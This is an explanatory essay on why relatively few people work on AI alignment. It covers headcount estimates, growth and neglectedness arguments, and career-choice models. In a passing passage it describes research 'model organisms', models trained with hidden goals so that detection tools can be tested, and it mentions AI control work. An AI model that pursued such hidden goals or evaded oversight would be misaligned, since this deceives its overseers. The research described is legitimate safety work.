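# Why so few people work on AI alignment: neglectedness, talent and career choice

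## What alignment work is and what the question asks

AI alignment is research on making AI systems, including systems more capable than people, pursue what their developers and users intend. It is part of AI safety, the wider field of preventing severe harm from AI. AI safety also includes other technical work, such as stopping criminals from misusing a model, and AI governance, which is work on the laws, standards and company rules for building and using AI. Many researchers, including staff at the leading AI companies, say that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, but only a small share of AI researchers work on preventing one.

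Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, use these words a little differently. They use "alignment" for an AI system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. Alignment research, in this sense, is the work of giving systems this property and finding out whether they have it. Their glossary defines a safe system as one that is unlikely to cause harm, whether through misuse or malfunction. A model can therefore be well aligned with its user and still be unsafe, for example if it does exactly what the user wants and the user wants help with a biological weapon.

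Capabilities research aims to make AI systems able to do more, such as write longer programs or solve harder problems in mathematics. It differs from safety research in aim rather than method, and some projects serve both aims. Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, are those that train the most capable AI models. They employ safety researchers as well as capabilities researchers, so a person can work at one without working on capabilities.

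### A day's work

Most technical safety work falls somewhere between experiments on current systems and mathematical reasoning about future ones, according to *AI safety technical research*, a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. The experimental work is mostly programming, and it has more job openings than the theoretical work.

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, explains what many of the experiments are for. He thought in November 2025 that current models were pretty well aligned. Developers can find a fault, retrain the model and check again as long as a person can read a record of what the model did and judge whether it misbehaved. This stops working once the model's work is too complicated for a person to check, because nobody then knows the right answer. One of Hubinger's remedies is to build "model organisms",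 models that researchers deliberately misalign in a known way so that they can test whether a detection method finds the fault.

A researcher on such a project might start the day with the results of an overnight run. The team has trained a hidden goal into a model, and a tool for reading the model's internal activity detected the goal in some conversations but missed it in others. The researcher reads through the misses, guesses at a cause, discusses it with a colleague, rewrites part of the tool and starts another run before going home.

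That project is invented, but its schedule is based on that of Ethan Perez, one of ten researchers interviewed for *What is it like doing AI safety work*. Perez liked being able to build something during the day, run it at night and check it the next morning. A project took him about a month of brainstorming, one to six months of experiments and about a month of writing up. Alex Turner, another of the ten, spent about six hours coding on a day of experimental work, plus one hour reading and one or two in conversation. John Wentworth, a theorist, could spend the whole day at a whiteboard. The interviews date from several years ago, when researchers wrote more of their code by hand, and the interviewers warn that the ten are not a random sample.

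Governance work is harder to picture because it happens in many kinds of offices. In *A Day in the Life of a TechCongress Fellow*, Nickelson writes that "no two fellows have anything close to the same experience" in the program, which places people with technical knowledge in the US Congress. Some people in governance do research. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy and strategy research* cites the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank whose staff took up export controls on AI in 2019, when the subject was niche, and later testified to Congress about controls on hardware. Others draft bills and regulations, or work out how an agency can apply them. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* says this kind of work is often a bigger bottleneck than good ideas.

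Others enforce the rules. The EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that helps carry out the EU's AI Act, advertised for technology specialists to join the teams that supervise AI companies (EU AI Office, 2026). The office can order a company to correct a fault and can fine it. A specialist might spend the morning reading a company's filing on the safety tests of its newest model, then discuss with lawyers whether those tests satisfy the law, and spend the afternoon drafting questions for the company.

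### The puzzle as it looked in 2023

Leopold Aschenbrenner gave an early and much-quoted version of the puzzle in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay dated 29 March 2023. He told readers that they were probably wrong to think many people were working on the problem. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that matches or surpasses people at almost all mental tasks.) The essay's figures no longer describe the field.

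The essay, on the site For Our Posterity, starts from a count of about 300 full-time technical safety researchers, which Aschenbrenner found plausible on a generous reading. He compared this with the 30,000 people who attended a single machine learning conference in 2021, and guessed that the world had at least 100,000 machine learning researchers, or roughly 300 for every safety researcher. The ratio was better inside AI companies, though the numbers were tiny. OpenAI had about seven of its roughly 400 staff on its "scalable alignment" team, which worked on aligning systems too capable for people to supervise. Anthropic had perhaps 20 to 30 people, out of somewhat over 100, working on alignment and interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings).

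He wrote that OpenAI "would love to hire more alignment researchers" but that few great researchers were focusing on the problem. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within 20 years at about 5%, and he thought alignment was solvable. He considered the lack of progress so far almost no evidence that alignment was unsolvable, because the same quality and amount of effort would not have been enough to build GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time.

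The danger was grave, the problem looked solvable and an employer wanted to hire, yet the team had only seven people. This is puzzling even though the figures are rough. In his summary, Aschenbrenner called all 100,000 machine learning researchers "capabilities researchers", but many of them do nothing to advance the most capable systems. He also extrapolated the total from attendance at one conference. Still, a ratio of 100 to one would have surprised his readers almost as much.

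### Few compared with what?

People who say that "so few" work on AI alignment may be comparing that number with all AI researchers, with the size of the risk that people say they believe in, or with the number of people the field could put to use. Each comparison has to be judged on different evidence.

Comparing the number of safety researchers with the number of all AI researchers requires counting both groups the same way. The usual unit is the full-time equivalent (FTE), which is one person's full-time work or the same amount shared among part-timers. Five professors who each spend a fifth of their time on alignment count as one FTE. Aschenbrenner's ratio mixed its units, comparing full-time safety researchers with an estimate of all AI researchers based on conference attendance. Careful counts of both groups would establish the ratio but not whether alignment has too few researchers,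 since a small problem needs few people however many work on the rest of AI.

Comparing people's beliefs about AI risk with the work they do can show whether they act on what they say. With about eight billion people alive, a 5% chance of human extinction is equivalent in expectation to 400 million deaths (0.05 × 8 billion). We might expect anyone who sincerely believes the chance is that high to do something about it, or at least to want somebody to. To find out whether they do, researchers would need to survey the same people about their beliefs and their work, and ask those who work on something else why. Some may have good reasons. A person can think the danger is real and also think that nothing they could do would reduce it, and the 5% chance of extinction doesn't measure how likely one more researcher is to prevent it.

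Whether the field could use more people depends on marginal value, which is the good that one more person or dollar would do given the people and money already there. Marginal value can be small even when the field as a whole does enormous good. It can also be small in a field with hardly anyone in it, if nobody has time to supervise a newcomer. 80,000 Hours describes technical safety research as highly neglected and in strong need of skilled people, but warns in the same guide that a shortage of managers makes jobs difficult to get.

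The EU AI Office is one example of how people argue about this. It has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety*. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, had argued that the safety and compliance units alone should have at least 200, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. That is one politician's judgement of what the work requires. Better evidence would be unfilled vacancies, tasks left undone for lack of staff, and a record of what similar teams achieved after they grew.

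People who agree about the headcount can still disagree about how many more people the field could use. A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of Hubinger's post argued that alignment was on track, that current levels of investment seemed to be working, and that people outside Anthropic "should go do something else". Hubinger agreed that the current level was working, but expected the problem to get substantially harder. They disagreed about how hard alignment will become, which can't be resolved by counting researchers.

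A more radical objection appeared in the replies to the Effective Altruism Forum copy of Aschenbrenner's essay. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.) One commenter argued that an AI system aligned with humanity in general may be impossible even in principle, because people, companies and countries have conflicting interests. Recruiting more talent would then do harm, the commenter said, by giving AI companies a reason to continue and everyone else the impression that clever people had the problem under control. The commenter wanted the effort to go into slowing or stopping AI development. Another reader replied that this target was too high, since a system aligned with almost any psychologically normal human being would still be an acceptable outcome. That seems right, and it fits the definition of alignment used here, which requires only that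 a system do what its developers and users intend. But it does not show that even this narrower task is possible. If it is not, alignment research could use almost no extra people, however great the danger.

### From having the skills to doing the work

A person who could do this work has to pass several steps before actually doing it, and the field can lose people at every one. In simplified form:

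number at work = people with the skills × share persuaded × share who want to switch × share who find a place × share who stay

Each share in the table is a fraction of the people who passed the previous step. For example, "Share who want to switch" is the fraction of persuaded people who would like to change jobs. All the numbers are invented. The last column shows how many people would work on alignment if only that step's share rose by ten percentage points.

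| Step | Share who pass (invented) | People left | At work if this share rose by ten points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have the skills | – | 100,000 | – |
| Are persuaded of the danger | 50% | 50,000 | 2,880 |
| Want to switch | 20% | 10,000 | 3,600 |
| Find a place | 30% | 3,000 | 3,200 |
| Stay | 80% | 2,400 | 2,700 |

Half of the skilled people accept that the danger is real, a fifth of those want to act on it, nearly a third of those succeed, and most of them stay. Only 2.4% of the original 100,000 end up working on alignment, though no single step sounds disastrous. Even if half passed each step, only 6,250 would remain, or one in sixteen.

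The step to study first is the one that loses the largest share of people. In the table, that is wanting to switch, where 80% drop out. Persuasion loses more people (50,000 compared with 40,000), but the share matters more because the final number depends on multiplying together the shares who continue at each step. Raising one of these shares from s to s + d multiplies the final number by 1 + d/s, so an extra ten points increases it by half where the share is 20%, but only by an eighth where it is 80%. Ten points may be far harder to gain at one step than at another, however.

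The formula omits people who take a safety job for the pay or because the work interests them, without being persuaded of the danger, and it measures headcount rather than progress. More seriously, the shares can depend on one another. Suppose employers have a fixed 3,000 places. If a campaign persuades all 100,000 skilled people instead of half of them, 20,000 want to switch instead of 10,000. The share who find a place falls from 30% to 15%, so 10,000 more applicants fail to find one and the number at work at the end is still 2,400. In this case places are the binding constraint, meaning the input whose shortage limits output.

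## How many people work on AI safety

Stephen McAleese counted about 1,100 people working full-time on AI safety in September 2025. This included 620 full-time equivalents in technical work, at 68 active organisations, and 489 in non-technical work such as policy research and advocacy, at 45. His count for 2022 was about 400, roughly 300 of them in technical work. Other estimates range from almost nobody to a few thousand, mostly because people disagree about whom to count.

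### Counting by organisation

McAleese searched for AI safety organisations with Google and an AI research tool. He estimated how many people work on AI safety at each one from its team page, LinkedIn and published work, and he calls these estimates intuitive guesses. The largest technical organisations on his list include the UK government's AI Security Institute (50), Anthropic (40), METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do (31), and Google DeepMind (30). Most of the rest are small, and many are university groups of three to ten people.

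McAleese then fitted an exponential curve to the years 2010 to 2025 and got growth of 21% a year in technical FTEs. At that rate the field doubles every 3.6 years (ln 2 / ln 1.21). But the model gives every organisation its 2025 size from its first year, so it counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010. This overstates the early headcounts and understates the growth rate. A reader who knew the field in 2015 remembered at most 30 people working on existential risk from AI. The model's figure for that year is about 50, and McAleese agreed that the model was too high.

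Comparing his two counts avoids this problem and gives a faster growth rate of about 27% a year, from 300 technical FTEs to 620 in three years. Some of that growth comes from better searching, since the second list includes organisations that existed in 2022 but that he had missed. The two errors have opposite effects, so 20% to 30% a year seems a fair estimate for technical work.

The same comparison is useless for non-technical work because McAleese changed how he counted. It would give growth of about 70% a year, from 100 people to 489. He counted four or five people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research institute in Cambridge, in 2022 and 25 in 2025. A member of its staff replied that the institute also covers AI ethics and the humanities, and that perhaps a quarter of the 25 worked on the risks of very advanced AI, which would be about six people and almost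 no growth since 2022.

Other entries are too low. McAleese listed 10 technical safety staff at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a group at Berkeley, but a researcher there put the number at 18. The researcher also objected more generally that the count includes only people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations. It leaves out many Chinese groups and any professor who works solely on AI safety but whose laboratory has a different name. Someone who spends half the week on alignment and half on making models faster is counted as zero. McAleese accepted the point and said he was using these organisations as a proxy for the field.

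A less important mistake is that the technical table lists Apart Research twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other. Apart Research runs research competitions and training. A revised version of the count has 604 technical FTEs and 500 non-technical ones, so the total is still about 1,100.

### Who counts

Estimates already varied widely in 2022. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, said that year that there were about ten technical safety groups with about ten researchers each, or about 100 people in total. McAleese's estimate for the same year was three times as high.

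Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, estimated that there were about 400 people, three quarters of them technical, with a 90% confidence interval of 200 to 1,000. This counts only people who worked on the problem directly. Hilton thought that about 800 more had complementary roles, which would triple the total, but he was highly uncertain about this. He also left out people who were still training for a safety job, as *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people* explains. His data came partly from AI Watch, an online database in which a critic had found well-known researchers and whole organisations missing.

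80,000 Hours has since given a much higher estimate. In *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, it says that 1,100 may be an undercount, for the reason the Berkeley researcher gave, and estimates that a few thousand people focus on the most important risks from artificial general intelligence, but it gives no breakdown. It compares this with the Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity with 3,000 to 4,000 employees.

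Estimates are much lower when they count only people working on the alignment of systems far more capable than humans. *PSA*, a June 2026 post by two people who work in AI safety but say they don't work on alignment, names few who do: the Alignment Research Center, a newly announced organisation called Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind, and some scattered academics and independent researchers. It classes most other safety work as indirect, including policy, tests of dangerous capabilities, and AI control, which tries to stop a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned.

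A commenter replied that a few hundred people were doing direct alignment research. This commenter expected methods for supervising and understanding today's models to stay useful as models improve, and thought it a stretch to say that work isn't alignment just because it might not scale forever. Others in the discussion held that what works on current systems is little evidence of what will work on superintelligent ones, and that people who work on current systems will therefore drift towards methods that depend on the model being weak. Counting researchers can't settle this disagreement about which research will matter. But alignment as used here includes work on current systems, so "a few hundred" is the better figure.

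The estimates conflict less than they seem to because they count different groups. A few hundred people do alignment research, about 1,100 work at organisations with a safety label, and a larger number do related work elsewhere, though nobody has counted them well.

The labelled organisations would have about 1,500 FTEs in December 2026 if McAleese's technical count kept growing at 21% a year and his non-technical count at the 30% a year he fitted to it. This extrapolation has all the problems of the 2025 count.

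### Inside the frontier AI companies

McAleese's estimates are least reliable for the companies. He estimated that OpenAI had 15 technical safety researchers, Google DeepMind 30 and Anthropic 40. He based these numbers on the companies' research agendas and publications, and counted only teams that work on safety full-time. Readers found the numbers surprisingly small, and one thought that Google DeepMind's team had more than 40 people.

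A columnist's tally six months later was far higher. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, wrote that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. According to Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, Olson counted roughly 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of their more than 11,000 employees. About 200 of them were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, leaving around 170 at Google DeepMind and Anthropic combined.

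OpenAI can't have gone from 15 safety researchers to 200 in six months by hiring, so nearly all of that gap must come from how safety work is defined, and Olson's definition is unknown. Mentat points out that a company might use "safety" for the different jobs of alignment research, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults), policy, and trust and safety, which deals with abuse by users. Still, the tally gives some idea of how many people McAleese could have missed. His total of 1,100 includes 105 FTEs at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, 20 of them in governance. Replacing those 105 with 373 would raise the total to nearly 1,400.

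The 3.4% is safety's share of all employees, not of researchers, and most employees of an AI company are not researchers. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) found that research made up only 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI in March 2026, while sales and related work made up 31% and 28%. They warn that vacancies are a poor guide to existing staff. The companies don't publish how many of their employees do research. To take an invented figure, if a fifth of the 11,000 employees did research, and all 373 safety staff were among them, safety's share of research staff would be 17%, five times the published figure.

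Sales hiring can also lower safety's share of all staff without changing its share of research. Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026), a polemical article, reports that OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to reach 8,000 by the end of the year. OpenAI would have to add about 155 safety staff to its 200 to keep the same proportion.

Safety staff may become even harder to count. In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded its seven-person Mission Alignment team and moved its members to other work in the company. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that in July the company put its safety and research teams under one leader, with the new title of VP of Research and Safety. This was the second such merger in less than two years. A merger doesn't necessarily reduce safety work, but it makes it harder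 for outsiders to tell who is doing that work.

### Compared with all AI researchers

The number of AI safety researchers is still usually compared with Aschenbrenner's guess of 100,000 machine learning researchers, a figure Todd also used in 2022. McAleese's figure of 620 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety is about one for every 160 machine learning researchers. McAleese would count only people who advance the state of the art, and thought 100,000 was far too high. If a tenth of the 100,000 do that, the ratio is one to 16.

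For the United States, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) separates people who build AI systems from people who use AI tools in other jobs. It counts a job as AI development only if it needs specialised skills and contributes directly to the technical development of AI systems. This group is a better comparison than conference attendees, though it too includes many people who never work with a frontier model.

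Papers on AI safety are easier to count than the people working on it. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks research worldwide, uses a machine learning model to identify articles related to AI safety. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* found about 45,000 such articles between 2018 and 2023, or about 2% of all AI research.

The latest edition covers 2019 to 2024 and implies that about 3% of AI articles are about safety. ETO lists 11,829 safety articles with an American author, or 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 worldwide. It lists 459,932 AI articles overall with a Chinese author, or 25% of the world total, which implies about 1.84 million. Dividing the first total by the second gives 3.1%, though rounding in the published percentages could move this by 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points. The table shows how the share varies by country, and its last three columns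 are the ones to compare.

| Country | Safety articles, 2019–2024 | All AI articles, 2019–2024 | Safety share | Growth in safety articles | Growth in all AI articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 261,681 | 4.5% | 66% | 35% |
| China | 6,772 | 459,932 | 1.5% | 365% | 119% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 66,723 | 3.9% | 139% | 43% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 77,219 | 3.2% | 119% | 48% |
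| India | 2,327 | 186,797 | 1.2% | 1,481% | 212% |

The step from 2% to 3% is not good evidence of a trend, because ETO reworked its data between the two editions. *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions more accurate information about authors' affiliations and a wider classification of research fields. The older edition gave American authors 30% of 45,000 articles, or about 13,500, which is more than the newer edition finds for a later period, even though American output was growing. The growth columns are better evidence because they come from a single edition. In all five countries, the number of safety articles grew faster than the number of AI articles in general.

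These articles cover far more than the work McAleese counted. No accepted definition of AI safety research exists, so ETO wrote its own, a very broad one that includes security and related concerns. It counts more than 9,000 articles a year. If McAleese's 1,100 people had written them all, they would have averaged at least eight each per year, so most of the authors must be people he did not count. Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences rank second and third in the world by number of safety articles, and neither is among his 70 technical entries.

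In 2026 a group of researchers used a language model to classify every paper accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine learning conferences, by its title and abstract. Safety papers rose from 0.3% of the total in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, a figure that excludes that year's NeurIPS. Dedicated safety organisations and funders were involved in five of the nine safety papers in 2019, but only 150 of the 954 that the researchers could check in 2026.

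This gives a rough test of the "few thousand" estimate. If people outside those organisations wrote as many conference papers each as people inside, the 620 technical FTEs would correspond to about 3,900 in the whole field (620 × 954 / 150). That is probably too high, because safety organisations put much of their work into reports and blog posts instead of conference papers, and the matching missed perhaps a tenth of the links to them. The classifier also accepted papers on narrow topics only loosely connected to catastrophic risk. Still, the calculation makes a few thousand plausible if the field is defined as loosely as the classifier defined it.

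### Is the share rising or falling?

The number of technical AI safety researchers can grow while their share of AI research shrinks. If technical safety grew at 21% a year and AI research as a whole at 35%, safety's share would fall by about 10% a year (1.21 / 1.35 ≈ 0.90). It would halve in a little over six years, while the number of safety researchers more than tripled.

The 35% is the midpoint of the 30% to 40% range that one of McAleese's readers proposed for growth in capabilities research, and the evidence for that range is thin. The reader noted that OpenAI had grown from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000, that Anthropic and DeepMind had more than tripled, and that the number of machine learning papers was doubling roughly every two years. But company headcounts include employees who don't do research, such as salespeople. Doubling every two years is annual growth of 41%,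 but the number of papers rises faster than the number of researchers if each researcher writes more.

Other counts of papers show slower growth. ETO's *The state of global AI research* found that AI research more than doubled between 2017 and 2022, which requires growth of only about 15% a year. Accepted papers at the three big conferences grew by about 29% a year between 2019 and 2025. Conference papers are closer to frontier work than the average AI article, but counting them still measures output.

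Whether safety's share of AI research is rising or falling depends on which of these rates is right. If safety grows at 21% a year, its share falls by 7% a year if AI research grows at 30%, falls by 14% if AI research grows at 40%, and rises by about 5% if AI research grows at 15%. If safety grows at 27%, the growth rate between McAleese's two counts, its share would fall more slowly in the first two cases and rise faster in the third.

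Safety's share of AI research is clearly rising when measured by papers. It may be falling when measured by the number of people at dedicated organisations, but the data are too poor to tell. The share inside the frontier AI companies matters most to anyone worried about the next model, but it can't be measured by papers, because the companies publish much of their safety research and keep most of their work on making models more capable private.

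## The argument that neglected problems are worth joining

About 1,100 people work full-time on AI safety, and people in the field often give its small size as a reason to join. They argue that an additional person makes more difference in a field of 300 than in one of 300,000. When Hilton estimated the number at around 300 in 2022, he called the problem very neglected and concluded that it might be the world's most pressing one.

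The argument comes from a framework that compares problems by their importance, tractability and neglectedness. According to the EA Forum's *ITN framework*, Holden Karnofsky developed it around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, the forerunner of the foundation Open Philanthropy. Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford gave it a mathematical form in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (2014).

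### Three factors that multiply

80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* splits the good that one more person would do into three factors. Importance, or scale, is how much better the world would be without the problem. Tractability, or solvability, is the share of the problem that a given proportional increase in effort would solve. Since 2017 80,000 Hours has measured it by what doubling the resources would achieve. Doubling might remove 10% to 100% of the damage from an easy problem, and 1% where progress is slow. Neglectedness is how few people, or how little money, the problem already has. As an equation:

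good done / extra person = (good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra person)

"% of problem solved" and "% increase in resources" each appear in one numerator and one denominator, so they cancel and leave good done per extra person. The table applies the equation, using invented numbers, to two problems that differ only in how many people work on them.

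| Factor | Unit | Field of 600 | Field of 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | Lives saved per 1% of the problem solved | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Tractability | % of the problem solved per 1% more resources | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Neglectedness | % more resources per extra person | 0.167 | 0.00167 |
| Product | Lives saved per extra person | 16.7 | 0.167 |

### Logarithmic returns

The equation is true of any problem because it only splits one quantity into three. So, as *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* points out, we can't learn anything about the prospects for future work from the equation by itself. The table gives a hundredfold difference because I assumed tractability was the same in both columns, and that assumption needs to be justified.

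The usual reason is that people take the best opportunities first, so later arrivals have harder or less useful things left to do. Cotton-Barratt proposed a "law of logarithmic returns" for areas made up of many dissimilar problems, such as a field of research. He meant a law in the loose sense of Moore's law, a good first approximation over a reasonable range. If R is the number of people in the field and k is a constant for how tractable it is, then

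progress = k · ln(R) + a constant

One more person adds k · ln(R + 1) − k · ln(R), which is very close to k/R. Someone who joins a field of 600 people therefore adds about k/600, a hundred times as much as someone who joins a field of 60,000. Doubling a field of any size adds about 0.69k, so 600 recruits to the smaller field achieve as much as 60,000 recruits to the larger one.

Much of the evidence comes from fields where resources grew exponentially while output stayed steady, as expected if returns are logarithmic. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries had come at a constant rate while the resources for science grew exponentially. Cotton-Barratt found the same pattern in American drug approvals. Thomas Kwa's *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* adds the example of mathematics, where a roughly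 constant percentage of conjectures had been proved each year while the number of mathematicians grew exponentially.

Cotton-Barratt also showed how to estimate k. If spending on medical research grows by 3% a year and healthy life expectancy rises by six months a decade, each 3% increase adds 0.6 months and a doubling adds about 14. However, this attributes the whole improvement to research, and steady output can have other causes. Cotton-Barratt thought it unclear whether a shortage of easy discoveries fully explained the record on drugs. Most of his cases are also large, established fields. k/R is a sensible default for alignment, but nobody has measured it there.

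### From the formula to a career

The argument for joining AI safety can be laid out like this:

1. A person who wants to do good should join the problem where one more person does the most good.
2. The more people a problem already has, the less one more person adds, roughly in proportion to 1/R.
3. AI safety has few people compared with other large problems.
4. Preventing an AI catastrophe is at least as important as solving those other problems, and not so much harder that the difficulty cancels the advantage of a small field.
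5. So one more person does more good in AI safety, all else equal.

The "all else equal" condition assumes that people are interchangeable and that everyone else's choices are fixed. 80,000 Hours estimates that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times as much impact as the median. Someone who would be outstanding at vaccine research and mediocre at alignment could therefore lose the whole hundredfold advantage by switching. It still makes sense to compare problems by what one more person would add, but people choosing a career should consider what they themselves would add.

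### Very small fields

The formula k/R breaks down when a field is tiny. If nobody works on the problem, R is zero and the first person's contribution would be infinite. A field may need a minimum number of people to check one another's results, share tools and train newcomers. Below that size, each new person makes the others more productive, and a newcomer might do more good in a field of 60 than in a field of 6.

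80,000 Hours accepts that returns might increase at very small scales, but it isn't sure, because the first people to study a problem also find out whether it is worth studying. It considers increasing returns more likely within an organisation than across a whole problem. According to the EA Forum entry, the philosophers Will MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder replaced neglectedness in the framework with "leverage", which describes how the work already under way affects the value of more work. Leverage can go up or down as a field grows, so their version also covers constant and increasing returns.

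Returns in a young field may also diminish, but more slowly than a logarithm implies. Cotton-Barratt cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler, which found that the number of first-rate contributors grows with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with its square root in new fields. If progress grows with the square root of R, a person joining 600 others adds ten times as much as a person joining 60,000, rather than the hundred times a logarithm implies. Cotton-Barratt doubted that counting first-rate contributors is a good measure of progress. Still, technical AI safety is a young field with about 600 people. It is probably past the size at which returns increase, but the advantage of joining it may be closer to tenfold than a hundredfold.

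### Neglected for a good reason

A problem may be neglected because informed people have looked at it and decided that it was hopeless or wasn't real. 80,000 Hours says neglectedness is a good guide only when others neglect a problem for bad reasons. Its example is ageing, which it says causes almost two thirds of the world's ill health. Very few research institutes try to prevent the causes of ageing, partly because many scientists think this is very hard to do.

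The reply is that problems are often neglected for bad reasons. 80,000 Hours argues that if you care about something X times as much as the average person does, you should expect to have X times as much impact (by your own lights) by working on it, because others will have left good opportunities untouched. It thinks society drastically undervalues future generations. We should also expect companies to do too little to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe, even if the work is feasible, because a company that does this work pays the full cost and gets only a small part of the benefit.

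Both sides can be right, and an invented example shows how large the two effects might be. Suppose someone who hasn't seen the headcount thinks alignment is equally likely to be workable or hopeless, and that people neglect 20% of workable problems and 80% of hopeless ones. On learning that people neglect alignment, they should lower the chance that it is workable from 50% to 20%, which divides the expected value of joining by 2.5. But the small headcount multiplies that value by 100 compared with a field of 60,000. The evidence would have to lower the chance to 0.5% to cancel this advantage.

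So neglect is a reason to discount the value of joining, but only very strong evidence that the problem is hopeless would reduce that value to zero. The right discount depends on whether AI researchers outside the field have examined the danger and dismissed it, or accept it and stay out for other reasons.

### Counting the same fact twice

Robert Wiblin, in *The Important/Neglected/Tractable framework needs to be applied with care*, warned that the three factors overlap. Neglect alone can therefore supply most of the case for working on a problem. Besides earning the problem a high score for neglectedness, it can raise the score for importance, since the problem remains serious because nobody has dealt with it, and for tractability, since nobody has yet tried the most promising approaches.

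The equation avoids this if people stick to its definitions. In it, tractability means what doubling the field would achieve, and a small field has an advantage only because doubling it takes fewer people. But anyone who scores the factors by general impression can easily make the mistake.

Low tractability can also undo the advantage. Kwa claims that most problems fall within a hundredfold range of tractability, given logarithmic returns and some other assumptions. I think Kwa is usually right to treat this range as narrow, since problems differ enormously in scale and in the attention they get. But in the comparison of 600 people with 60,000, a hundredfold difference in tractability would exactly cancel the difference in neglectedness.

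Another mistake is to measure importance for one problem and neglectedness for another. Suppose that 300 people do alignment research and 1,100 work on AI safety as a whole. Someone who counts the harm from every kind of AI catastrophe, but only the 300 alignment researchers, makes the case look almost four times as strong as it is. Some of that harm could come from a terrorist using an obedient model, which alignment research would do little to stop. 80,000 Hours warns about this mistake, and also warns that narrowly defined problems tend to rank higher. For example, "combating malaria" looks more pressing than "global health" because malaria is an unusually promising part of global health.

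The boundaries drawn around a problem can also hide good opportunities. Linda Linsefors and Amber Dawn argued in *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* (2023) that a crowded problem may contain an approach that hardly anyone is trying. They conceded that solutions are harder to list than problems, and that nobody has thought of some of them yet. But for someone choosing a job, the number of people working on an approach seems at least as relevant as the number in the field.

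### What counts as work on the problem

Much of the progress on a problem can come from people who aren't trying to solve it. For example, 80,000 Hours thinks most progress on preventing ageing is probably a by-product of other biomedical research. When it rates how neglected a problem is, it usually counts only direct effort. It accounts for indirect work when it rates tractability, because doubling the direct effort will achieve less where other people's work already produces most of the progress.

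*The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* argues that university research overlaps with safety research, so the field is less neglected than the usual counts imply, and that academia could eventually contribute far more than effective altruists. One reader agreed that the overlap exists but doubted that most of the related academic areas matter much for aligning artificial general intelligence. They also preferred the past ten years of safety work by effective altruists to everything done outside the movement.

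Companies also add indirect effort. A commenter on Hilton's post argued that AI companies would pursue interpretability and robustness (making models behave reliably in unfamiliar conditions) without encouragement, because both help them sell models. If so, a person who takes up that work to do good may add little, since someone else would have done it. Economists and career advisers call this replaceability. It is a reason to look for safety work that companies have no commercial motive to do.

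A headcount also measures a field at only one moment, but what matters is the total work people have done by the time a dangerous system arrives. Cotton-Barratt notes that research nobody does now will probably get done later. Suppose a field of 600 grows by 21% a year, McAleese's rate for technical safety, while a field of 60,000 stays the same size. Over ten years the small field does about 16,000 researcher-years of work and the large one does 600,000, or about 37 times as much. Growth alone therefore removes almost two thirds of the hundredfold advantage.

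### When nobody knows how hard the problem is

Logarithmic returns suit a field with many separate problems. Alignment might instead be a single problem that researchers either solve or don't. Even then, one more person could contribute without supplying the final step.

Cotton-Barratt models this case by assuming that a problem has a difficulty D, and that people solve it completely once they have spent D resources on it and not at all before. Nobody knows D, even to the nearest factor of ten, so he spreads the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale between x, the least effort that could plausibly be enough, and y, the most that could plausibly be needed. D is then as likely to lie between 1,000 and 10,000 researcher-years as between 10,000 and 100,000.

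The chance of success by the time people have spent z is the part of the range they have covered:

ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

The slope of this curve is the chance, judged before the work begins, that one more unit of effort at z solves the problem. It is 1 / (z · ln(y/x)). If people have already spent z and failed, the range below z drops out, and the chance that the next unit succeeds rises to

1 / (z · ln(y/z))

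Suppose, for illustration, that x is 1,000 researcher-years and y is a million. After 10,000 years of failed work, the next researcher-year has about one chance in 46,000 of solving the problem. After 100,000 years, it has about one in 230,000. With ten times the effort, the chance falls by a factor of five rather than ten, because failure has also ruled out the easier possibilities and narrowed the range that is left. The result isn't very sensitive to the guess about y. Raising this upper limit a hundredfold, to 100 million, only halves the first chance, to about one in 92,000.

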